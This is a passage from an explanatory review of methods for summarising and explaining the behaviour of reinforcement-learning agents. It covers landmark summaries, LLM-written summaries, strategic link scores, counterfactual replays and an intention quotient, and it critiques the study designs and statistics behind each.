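Sreedharan and colleagues studied how people choose waypoints. Their method, TLdR, summarises a policy by its landmarks, the facts that come true on every run to the goal. They start from the idea that people break long plans into subgoals, which they call well known in psychology. They cite, among other work, a 2016 study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. But knowing that people generally use subgoals doesn't tell us which ones they choose, or whether these are bottlenecks.

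The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half got a version of the airport trip and half got a policy for delivering a package. Each participant read a description of the policy graph, without probabilities or rewards, and then a list of 13 facts in random order. They then picked the four that would make the best subgoals in a summary. The list included six landmarks in the travel scenario and five in the delivery scenario.

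Sreedharan and colleagues excluded anyone who incorrectly answered either of two factual questions about the policy. This left 41 people and 164 choices, of which 125, or 76.2%, were landmarks. Someone choosing at random would pick landmarks 6/13 (46%) of the time in the travel scenario and 5/13 (38%) in the delivery scenario.

The significance test compared the number of landmarks each person chose with the number of other facts, so its baseline was two landmarks out of four. This was stricter than a comparison with random choice, which would give an average of 1.85 or 1.54 landmarks. The p-values were 0.0000093 for travel and 0.000533 for delivery, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

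A third of the sample, 19 people, had their answers discarded. Some may have been careless, but others may have found the policy hard to follow, even in a scenario written for a survey. The 76.2% figure therefore comes from people who had understood the policy, while a summary is mainly for people who have not.

Familiarity could also explain some of the choices. Anyone who has caught a plane might list the airport as a stage of the trip without looking at the policy. To check this, a researcher could keep the scenario but change the policy so that different facts became landmarks, then see whether people's choices changed. People may also have preferred facts that appear on many branches, even if not on all of them. A harder test would include facts that come true on nearly every run, such as 19 out of 20. If people chose these as often as landmarks, it would matter less to them whether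 a fact comes true on every run than how common it is.

### Natural waypoints and informative ones

People may learn little from a waypoint they find natural, depending on what they already know. Every way of catching the flight goes through the airport, so an experienced traveller learns nothing about this policy from "at the airport". "In a taxi" is more informative if other policies use the train. Sreedharan and colleagues designed their summaries for users who may not know the task, and those users could learn something even from "at the airport".

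In the nine-state example, learning only that the agent passes through J doesn't help someone predict where it will end up, because the probability of reaching R2 is 0.6 at both S and J. J would still be an obvious choice for a summary because it is on every route.

Which landmarks are useful also depends on the reader's purpose. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a rover on another planet, where an engineer would want landmarks about fuel and the engine, while a geologist would want those about rock samples. A summary with every landmark could make it hard for either of them to find what they need. The survey did not give participants such a purpose.

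The survey also ended once people had chosen their facts. A second group could have read the chosen facts, without seeing the policy, and answered questions about what the agent does. Comparing their answers with those of a third group that read the rejected facts would show whether the popular facts are also more useful.

### Landmarks on planning problems

The second evaluation of TLdR involved no participants. Sreedharan and colleagues counted landmarks in four planning domains and averaged the counts over five problems per domain, or four in Triangle Tireworld. Dividing the average number of states by the average number of landmarks gives a rough measure of how much a summary shortens the policy.

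| Domain | Policy landmarks | States the policy can reach | States per landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 6.25 | 3,973 | 636 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 8.8 | 104.8 | 11.9 |
| Tireworld | 1.8 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| Elevator | 7 | 13.2 | 1.9 |

The saving in length varies a lot. In Elevator it is small, with seven landmarks in place of about 13 states. In Triangle Tireworld it is huge, but such a short list must leave out most of what the policy does when something goes wrong. These counts don't measure what a reader could do with the summaries.

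In one Exploding Blocksworld problem, the agent stacks ten blocks, any of which may explode when the agent puts it down. Nothing can stand on a block that has exploded. The goal consists of five facts, and the policy can reach 362 states. The landmark diagram shows the order in which the policy achieves the goal facts. Readers couldn't work out this order from the goal alone, since five facts that come true one at a time could do so in 5! = 120 orders. To test whether the diagram helps people predict the agent's behavior, a study could ask them which goal fact the agent will achieve next, with and without the diagram.

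### Preferred summaries, similar accuracy

A larger study, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), measured both preference and performance for a different kind of explanation: summaries of agents written by a large language model. The researchers recorded 50 episodes per agent, turned each observation and action into words, and asked the model to describe the agent's patterns of behaviour. They compared the text with video summaries from the version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing near-identical moments.

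The agents played a game in which they had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see everything in front of it, another saw only a 3 × 3 area, and a third acted at random. The first two succeeded in 93% and 77% of episodes, and the random agent never succeeded. The study had 192 participants after exclusions.

In the first task, participants watched two minutes of one agent's play and then rated both summaries of that agent. The text got higher ratings on every measure, including clarity, completeness, usefulness and accuracy. When asked which was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the text.

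In the second task, each participant received only text or only video summaries. For each summary, they watched three clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a different agent, and picked the agent that the summary described. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), and neither group had the higher success rate for all three. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

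One kind of summary could still be moderately better than the other, because with about 96 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in success rates can be as large as 14 percentage points. The groups may also have been more alike because all the participants had seen both kinds of summary for one agent in the first task. Still, participants had a large and clear preference for one kind, and the study detected no matching gain in accuracy, so ratings are a poor substitute for a test.

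The comments suggest why people liked the text. One participant wrote that the video seemed to show the agent turning at random, and that the summary explained why. But the language model had only descriptions of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gave was an interpretation. Six graduate students who checked the summaries gave them an average precision of 0.82, counting partly correct points as half. None of the students who judged the agent in a maze-like game accepted the claim that it "frequently checks for walls". A reader without the recordings can't tell such a claim from a correct one, and may find both equally satisfying.

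Bottlenecks would have helped only a little in this matching task. Any agent that succeeds has to get the key and then unlock the door, so the far-sighted and short-sighted agents share these bottlenecks. They differ in how they search for the key, which a list of bottlenecks would not show.

*State2Explanation* (2023) tested several kinds of explanation with 75 novices at Connect 4 and 105 at Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with 15 people in each condition. Participants in every explanation condition believed that their explanations had improved their understanding of the task. This is another reason to be careful with ratings, since they give little help in choosing between explanations if people rate all of them as helpful.

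### Asking for a forecast

Admoni and colleagues report that earlier video summaries helped people predict an agent's behaviour, but that people's conclusions depended heavily on which examples they saw. Sreedharan and colleagues describe another approach, which selects states and actions to help people guess the rest of the policy. Neither the SSX study nor the TLdR study measured how well people could predict an agent's behaviour.

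A direct test of path and bottleneck explanations would show people a starting state and ask where the agent will end up. It should also ask how likely they think that outcome is. The table applies this test to the nine-state example, with four imaginary readers predicting where the agent will end up from S. The last column is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting R2 as 1 and R1 as 0, so lower is better.

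| What the reader has | Forecast for R2 | Correct region | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely path | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| B marked as the agent's target | 100% | 60% | 0.40 |
| The reach probabilities | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |

The last two readers both name R2 and are right equally often, so asking only about the region would not distinguish them. The reader who treats B as a certain target is overconfident and has a higher squared error than someone with no explanation. That reader may also be the more satisfied of the two, since a single target is easier to grasp than a set of probabilities.

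The difference between 0.24 and 0.25 is too small to detect in a few episodes, because each outcome is random. When the policy graph is known, a researcher can avoid this noise by comparing the forecast with the true reach probability. The squared errors, in the order of the table, are 0.36, 0.01, 0.16 and 0. Such a test would also need unfamiliar starting states, since someone who has seen the agent's route from a state can answer from memory.

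## What happens when a route is blocked

A policy graph shows where the agent goes, but not what it would do if its environment were slightly different. Suppose an agent always walks through a certain room on its way to a reward. It may enter the room only to reach the reward, or it may be drawn to the room itself, which happens to be next to the reward. The graph is the same in both cases. To tell which is true, we have to block the way from the room to the reward and see whether the agent still goes in.

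### One graph, two purposes

More observation can't replace this test, as a small example from Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, makes clear. The world has two states, S1 and S2. An agent that starts in S1 makes two moves and tries to maximise its total undiscounted reward. In S1, action A1 keeps it where it is and action A2 takes it to S2. The rewards follow one of two schemes, α or β:

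| Move | Reward under α | Reward under β |
|---|---|---|
| A1 in S1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 in S1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A1 in S2 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 in S2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Under both schemes the best plan is A2 twice, for a total of 3. The two agents have the same policy in the same world, so they have the same policy graph, with the same paths, bottlenecks and reach probabilities.

If A2 becomes unavailable in S2, the agent under α stays in S1, because staying earns 1 + 1 = 2 and moving to S2 earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Under β, the agent still moves, because moving earns 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and staying earns 2. The α agent had been going to S2 to take A2, whereas the β agent's reward for the move itself is high enough to make going worthwhile without A2.

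Marking the collected rewards on the graph would help here, but not in general, because the answer can depend on the reward for a move that the agent never makes. If A1 in S1 gave a reward of 0.5 under α instead of 1, the best plan and all the rewards along it would be unchanged. But after the block, moving would still earn 1.5 and staying only 1, so the agent would go to S2 anyway.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez call the earlier decision the set-up and the later one the pay-off. The **strategic link score** between them is

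score = π(a|s) − π′(a|s)

Here a is the set-up action in state s, π is the original policy, and π′ is the policy that the same planner produces when it may not use the pay-off decision. For the two moves to and from S2, the score is 1 − 0 = 1 under α and 1 − 1 = 0 under β. (The zero assumes that the agent has one fixed rule for S1. If it could act differently on its two visits, A1 followed by A2 would also earn 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the planner could choose either plan.)

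A score can't exceed the original probability of the set-up. In the nine-state example, suppose the agent chooses freely at J and can no longer get from B to R2. A planner that maximises reward then always chooses A. The probability of b1 falls from 0.2 to 0, so its score is only 0.2, even though the agent's only reason to go there is to reach R2. A single merged state b would score 0.6. The score for A is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, because the agent now chooses A more often.

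### Giving the pay-off away

The opposite test keeps the original action's outcome and guarantees the same outcome under another action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from this idea. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would make the different action just as good. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. An agent can also intend intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them.

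In the two-state example, this test agrees with the link score. If A1 also led from S1 to S2, it would earn 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 under α, more than the original plan, so the agent intended to reach S2. Under β it would earn 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, less than 3, so the agent did not intend to reach S2.

Both tests can fail when an agent has several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues describe someone who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax. Suppose the donation costs 10 and each benefit is worth 6 to her, so donating leaves her 8 better off. If one benefit disappears, she is still 2 better off and donates. If she can have one benefit without donating, she gains 6 by keeping her money and 8 by giving it away, so she still donates. Tested one at a time, none of the benefits seems to matter. Ward and colleagues therefore test sets of outcomes, and count an outcome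 as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and contains no smaller set that passes. Any two of the three benefits form such a set.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that their score has a similar limit, which matters for bottlenecks. Suppose the agent in the nine-state example could also leave S by an exit with half the reward of R1 or R2. It goes to J because J leads to the two larger rewards. If the way to only one of them is blocked, a reward-maximising agent still goes to J to reach the other, so the score is 0. Both ways must be blocked at once to show why the agent goes to J. Testing every pair of later decisions soon takes a lot of computation, since 20 decisions form 190 pairs.

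### Keys and doors

The first experiments used grid mazes in which the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a target. Some doors open only if the agent has walked over the right key. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez planned the agent's route with soft value iteration, a version of value iteration that gives better actions higher probabilities instead of always choosing the best one, and they set the randomness very low. To block a decision, they gave it a reward of minus infinity and ran the planner again. They then scored every pair of decisions along the most likely route, treating the earlier decision in each pair as the set-up.

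In the simplest maze, a long winding path leads to the target, and a key slightly off that path opens a door to a shortcut. The agent fetches the key and takes the shortcut. It stopped fetching the key when Hüyük and Doshi-Velez blocked the door, but not when they blocked an unrelated move. The scores linked the agent's first two moves towards the key to its ninth move through the door.

Two other mazes each had two keys and two doors. In the first, the keys opened separate shortcuts, and each key was linked to its own door but not to the other key or door. In the second, a single shortcut needed both keys, and the decisions to fetch them were linked to each other. A list of landmarks would contain both keys in both mazes, but it would not show that in the second maze neither key is useful without the other.

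All the mazes could still be solved with any one decision blocked, and the method depends on this. If a door were the only way to the target, blocking it would leave no plan better than any other, and a soft planner would spread its probability over all four directions. Every earlier move on the route would then seem linked to the door, even moves with no special connection to it. The test therefore works poorly for the most obvious bottlenecks, the states that every route must pass through.

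A route of 20 decisions has 210 scores, counting each decision's score with itself, but one new plan for each blocked decision is enough to calculate them all.

### Inferring the links from demonstrations

An observer who has only recorded behaviour has no planner to rerun. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tried to recover one by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour likely. They generated 10,000 demonstrations for each setting, inferred the rewards from them, blocked decisions in the inferred task and compared the resulting scores with the true ones.

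The scores became more accurate as the demonstrations became more varied, because varied demonstrations can reveal more about an agent's rewards. If both agents in the two-state example always take A2 twice, their demonstrations are identical, and no method can tell from them which agent has which rewards. If an agent occasionally tries other moves, and more often tries the ones that lose less reward, its demonstrations provide evidence about what those moves are worth to it. When the actions were almost uniformly random, the inferred rewards were wrong but the link scores were still accurate, because the correct score for every pair was then close to zero.

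These conditions favoured the inference method, which was given an exact model of the environment and the same kind of planner, with the same amount of randomness, that had produced the demonstrations. An auditor with a log of a trained network's behaviour would have to guess all of this. The method also does worst when behaviour varies little, as it tends to with well-trained agents.

### Advice that works only as a package

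Linked decisions also matter when someone copies only part of a strategy. Suppose a person in the two-state world always takes A1, for a total of 2, and an adviser recommends A2 in both states. If the person follows the advice only in the first state, the total falls to 1.5 under α but rises to 2.5 under β.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested this on 100 randomly generated tasks. In each, an agent travels along a row of ten nodes, with a penalty of 1 per node. Five shortcuts reduce this penalty, but each requires one or more of five preparations at the start, and each preparation adds a penalty of 0.1. A shortcut that requires two preparations reduces the journey's penalty by 0.4, for a net gain of 0.2. An agent that makes only one of the two can't use the shortcut and loses 0.1, unless that preparation also helps with another shortcut. The simulated agent used any shortcut available to it but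 never prepared for one unless told to.

The agent received the advice in one of three ways. When it could pick any of the recommended preparations, its worst-case result tended to be worse than with no advice. When it had to adopt all of them or none, it never did worse, but it improved much only if it was willing to make many changes. Grouping the linked preparations was safe and also helped agents that made only a few changes. The cut-off for a link was a score of 0.1, and no score could exceed 0.2 because the planner spread its first move evenly over all five preparations when it recommended all five.

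### Closing a road

The last experiment measured link scores without access to any planner. In a traffic simulator, drivers chose between a highway and a shorter main road with a lower speed limit. They could leave the main road for the highway at any of ten junctions, J1 to J10. On empty roads, the main road was about 5% quicker. After 10,000 time steps, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez closed the main road beyond J10 and ran the simulation for another 40,000. The best response for the traffic as a whole was to leave at J1 and use the highway, with its higher speed limit, for as long as possible.

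Most drivers responded much later. The share who stayed on the main road at J9 fell by 25 percentage points, the largest drop before J10. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez separately computed the best cooperative routing, for which the only link, apart from J10's link to itself, was at J1. They conclude that the drivers as a group respond rather short-sightedly.

The score at J1 was negative for the real traffic in the simulator because more drivers entered the main road after the closure than before it. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez attribute this to congestion. Some drivers had been avoiding the main road because it was full, and it became less crowded once others began to leave it. The link score therefore describes the combined flow and can be negative without any driver having planned ahead.

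Drivers may also respond late because they don't know about the closure, which is a simpler explanation than a short planning horizon. A link score assumes that the planner knows about the block in advance. A driver who hasn't heard of the closure, or sees its effects only in slower traffic near J10, will drive past J1 however far ahead they plan. Announcing the closure to every driver at the entrance would distinguish between the two explanations.

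### Three ways to block a state

"Blocking a state" can mean three different things. Suppose B is blocked in the nine-state example:

| Intervention | Probability of R1 | Probability of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B from the graph | 0.4 | 0 |
| Block B and run the same policy | depends on the policy at the block | 0 |
| Block B and plan again, if the agent chooses at J | 1 | 0 |
| Block B and plan again, if the environment chooses at J | 0.4 | 0 |

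**Deleting a node** takes only a new calculation on the existing graph. It shows which recorded routes depend on B and confirms that B is a must-pass state for R2. It does not show what the agent would do instead. In the table, the other 60% of episodes stop at b1, b2 or b3.

**Blocking a state while the policy stays fixed** requires a simulator or the real system, and enough runs to average out chance. It is the right test for finding out how an agent already in use will cope with a blocked state, but it can't reveal why the agent made its earlier moves. In the two-state example, both agents have the same policy, so both still go to S2 after the block, although only one of them has a reason to.

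The results are also hard to interpret if the block creates a situation that did not occur in training. Training adjusts the network's output for the states it encounters, and the output for a newly closed door is a by-product of those adjustments. The agent may turn back, walk into the door forever or do something unrelated. Two networks that behave identically in every familiar state may differ here. Whether the agent turns back is therefore weak evidence of whether it represents another route. Closing a door that the agent doesn't use is a useful control. If that also changes its route, the agent may be reacting to the unfamiliar sight rather than the loss of a route.

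Of these interventions, only blocking a state and letting the agent plan or train again tests what a decision was for. It also settles the ambiguity at J, since the agent changes its behaviour there only if it has a choice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents by this kind of response, roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

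A planning algorithm can quickly find a new plan in a small maze, but a neural network may need a complete training run for every blocked state. Training results also vary between runs, as the wide spread among Dash's grid agents showed. A change after one retraining could be due to the random seed, so a fair comparison needs several agents trained with the block and several without. Even then, the comparison only shows what this training process tends to produce under this reward. The network being explained may have kept a habit from early training that the retrained ones lack.

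### Replaying the roads not taken

In *Know your Trajectory* (December 2025), F, Jay and colleagues explain a recorded run by blocking one action at a time. At each state in the run, they forbid the original action, force a different one, and then let the agent continue with its unchanged policy. If all the alternatives turn out worse, they offer this as the reason the agent took this path and not another. The abstract describes the replays as starting from "critical states", but the procedure starts one from every state in the run, and the discussion leaves selecting a few critical states to future work.

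To choose the run, they score each state by taking the gap between the expected returns of its best and worst actions, as HIGHLIGHTS does, and multiplying it by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. They average these scores over each run, then pick the run with the best outcome from those with the highest averages. The runs came from all stages of training, so many were poor.

The new score was tested in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, and in Lunar Lander. In Acrobot, the five top-ranked runs took 68.8 steps on average, compared with 70.0 when the ranking used only the gap. The difference was much larger in Lunar Lander, where the top five earned an average reward of 207 in 319 steps, while those ranked by the gap alone earned 117 and lasted until the 1,000-step limit. Every replay of the top run chosen by the new score did worse than the original, taking longer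 in Acrobot and earning less in Lunar Lander. Some replays of the run chosen by the older score did better than the original.

The replays are less informative than this contrast suggests, because the method picked the original run for its good outcome. The best of many runs was probably partly lucky, so a replay from the same state would often do worse even with no action forbidden. Replaying from each state without forbidding an action would show how much of the difference comes from the change of action. The forced action may also lead to states the policy rarely encountered in training, and then the worse outcome reflects poor recovery more than a bad choice.

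An agent's decisions may not be linked even if changing one of them causes a clear loss. In the two-state example, forcing A1 on either move reduces the total from 3 to 1.5 under α and from 3 to 2.5 under β. Every alternative is worse under both schemes, but only the α agent moves to S2 for the sake of the next step.

### Comparing the agent with the best it could do

An investigator looking into an accident may be unable to retrain anything, but can still ask how much the agent did to bring the accident about. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the agent's reach probability for an event with the highest and lowest that any policy could achieve from the same state. Their intention quotient is

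ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P is the agent's own probability of reaching the event. The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to reach the event and 0 if it does as much as possible to avoid it. The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the agent's choices can change this probability. The value for a whole sequence of states is the average of their quotients, weighted by the scope of agency.

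Weighting states by scope of agency corrects a weakness of the intention scores from logs, which are high whenever an outcome is likely. At B in the nine-state example, R2 is certain, but the agent has only one move, so the scope of agency is 0 and B has no weight. At J, if the agent chooses freely, the scope is 1 and the quotient for R2 is 0.6. If the environment chooses at J, the scope is 0.

Their case study is a simulated collision between a car and a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. They compared the car only with policies that don't stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moves would otherwise set the standard for caution. They required an average scope of at least 0.5 for any verdict, and treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against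 it. (The printed definition counts a collision when the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres in either direction, which would include a car far down the road. Presumably they meant both directions.)

In the collision itself, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. They then varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility to produce similar collisions, five at a time, until the averages passed the thresholds. They repeated this for two other drivers:

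| Driver | Sequences examined | Quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Second | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | not intentional |

The three drivers were built by hand (Cano Córdoba, 2025, *Towards Responsible AI*), so the right answers were known. The first tries to reach the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance, the second ignores the pedestrian, and the third is cautious. The verdicts fit these designs, but nobody has yet compared the verdicts with people's judgments.

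The extra sequences don't clarify the original collision, which the car could do little to prevent. The average scope rose only because the new sequences gave the driver more control. The verdict is about how this driver behaves in similar situations. The average also depends on where a sequence ends. In the episode S, J, b2, B, R2, with a free choice at J, the scope is 1 at the first two states and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.4, which is too low for a verdict, although the agent had complete control over where it ended up.

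The quotient can't distinguish a goal from a side effect, since it depends only on the policy and the world. Both agents in the two-state example have a quotient of 1 for reaching S2. Bob's fire would also have a high quotient for destroying Alice's car if no other available action was more likely to destroy it.

Cano Córdoba points out that an agent with false beliefs can also seem to pursue a goal it doesn't have. A car that misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80 will consistently speed in slow zones, seemingly on purpose, even though it is trying to obey the limit. He argues that the test is still useful for accountability, because the faulty car is as dangerous to other road users as one that speeds deliberately. But an engineer repairing the car needs to know whether the fault is in its goal or its sign reader, and finding out requires looking inside the system or changing the signs.
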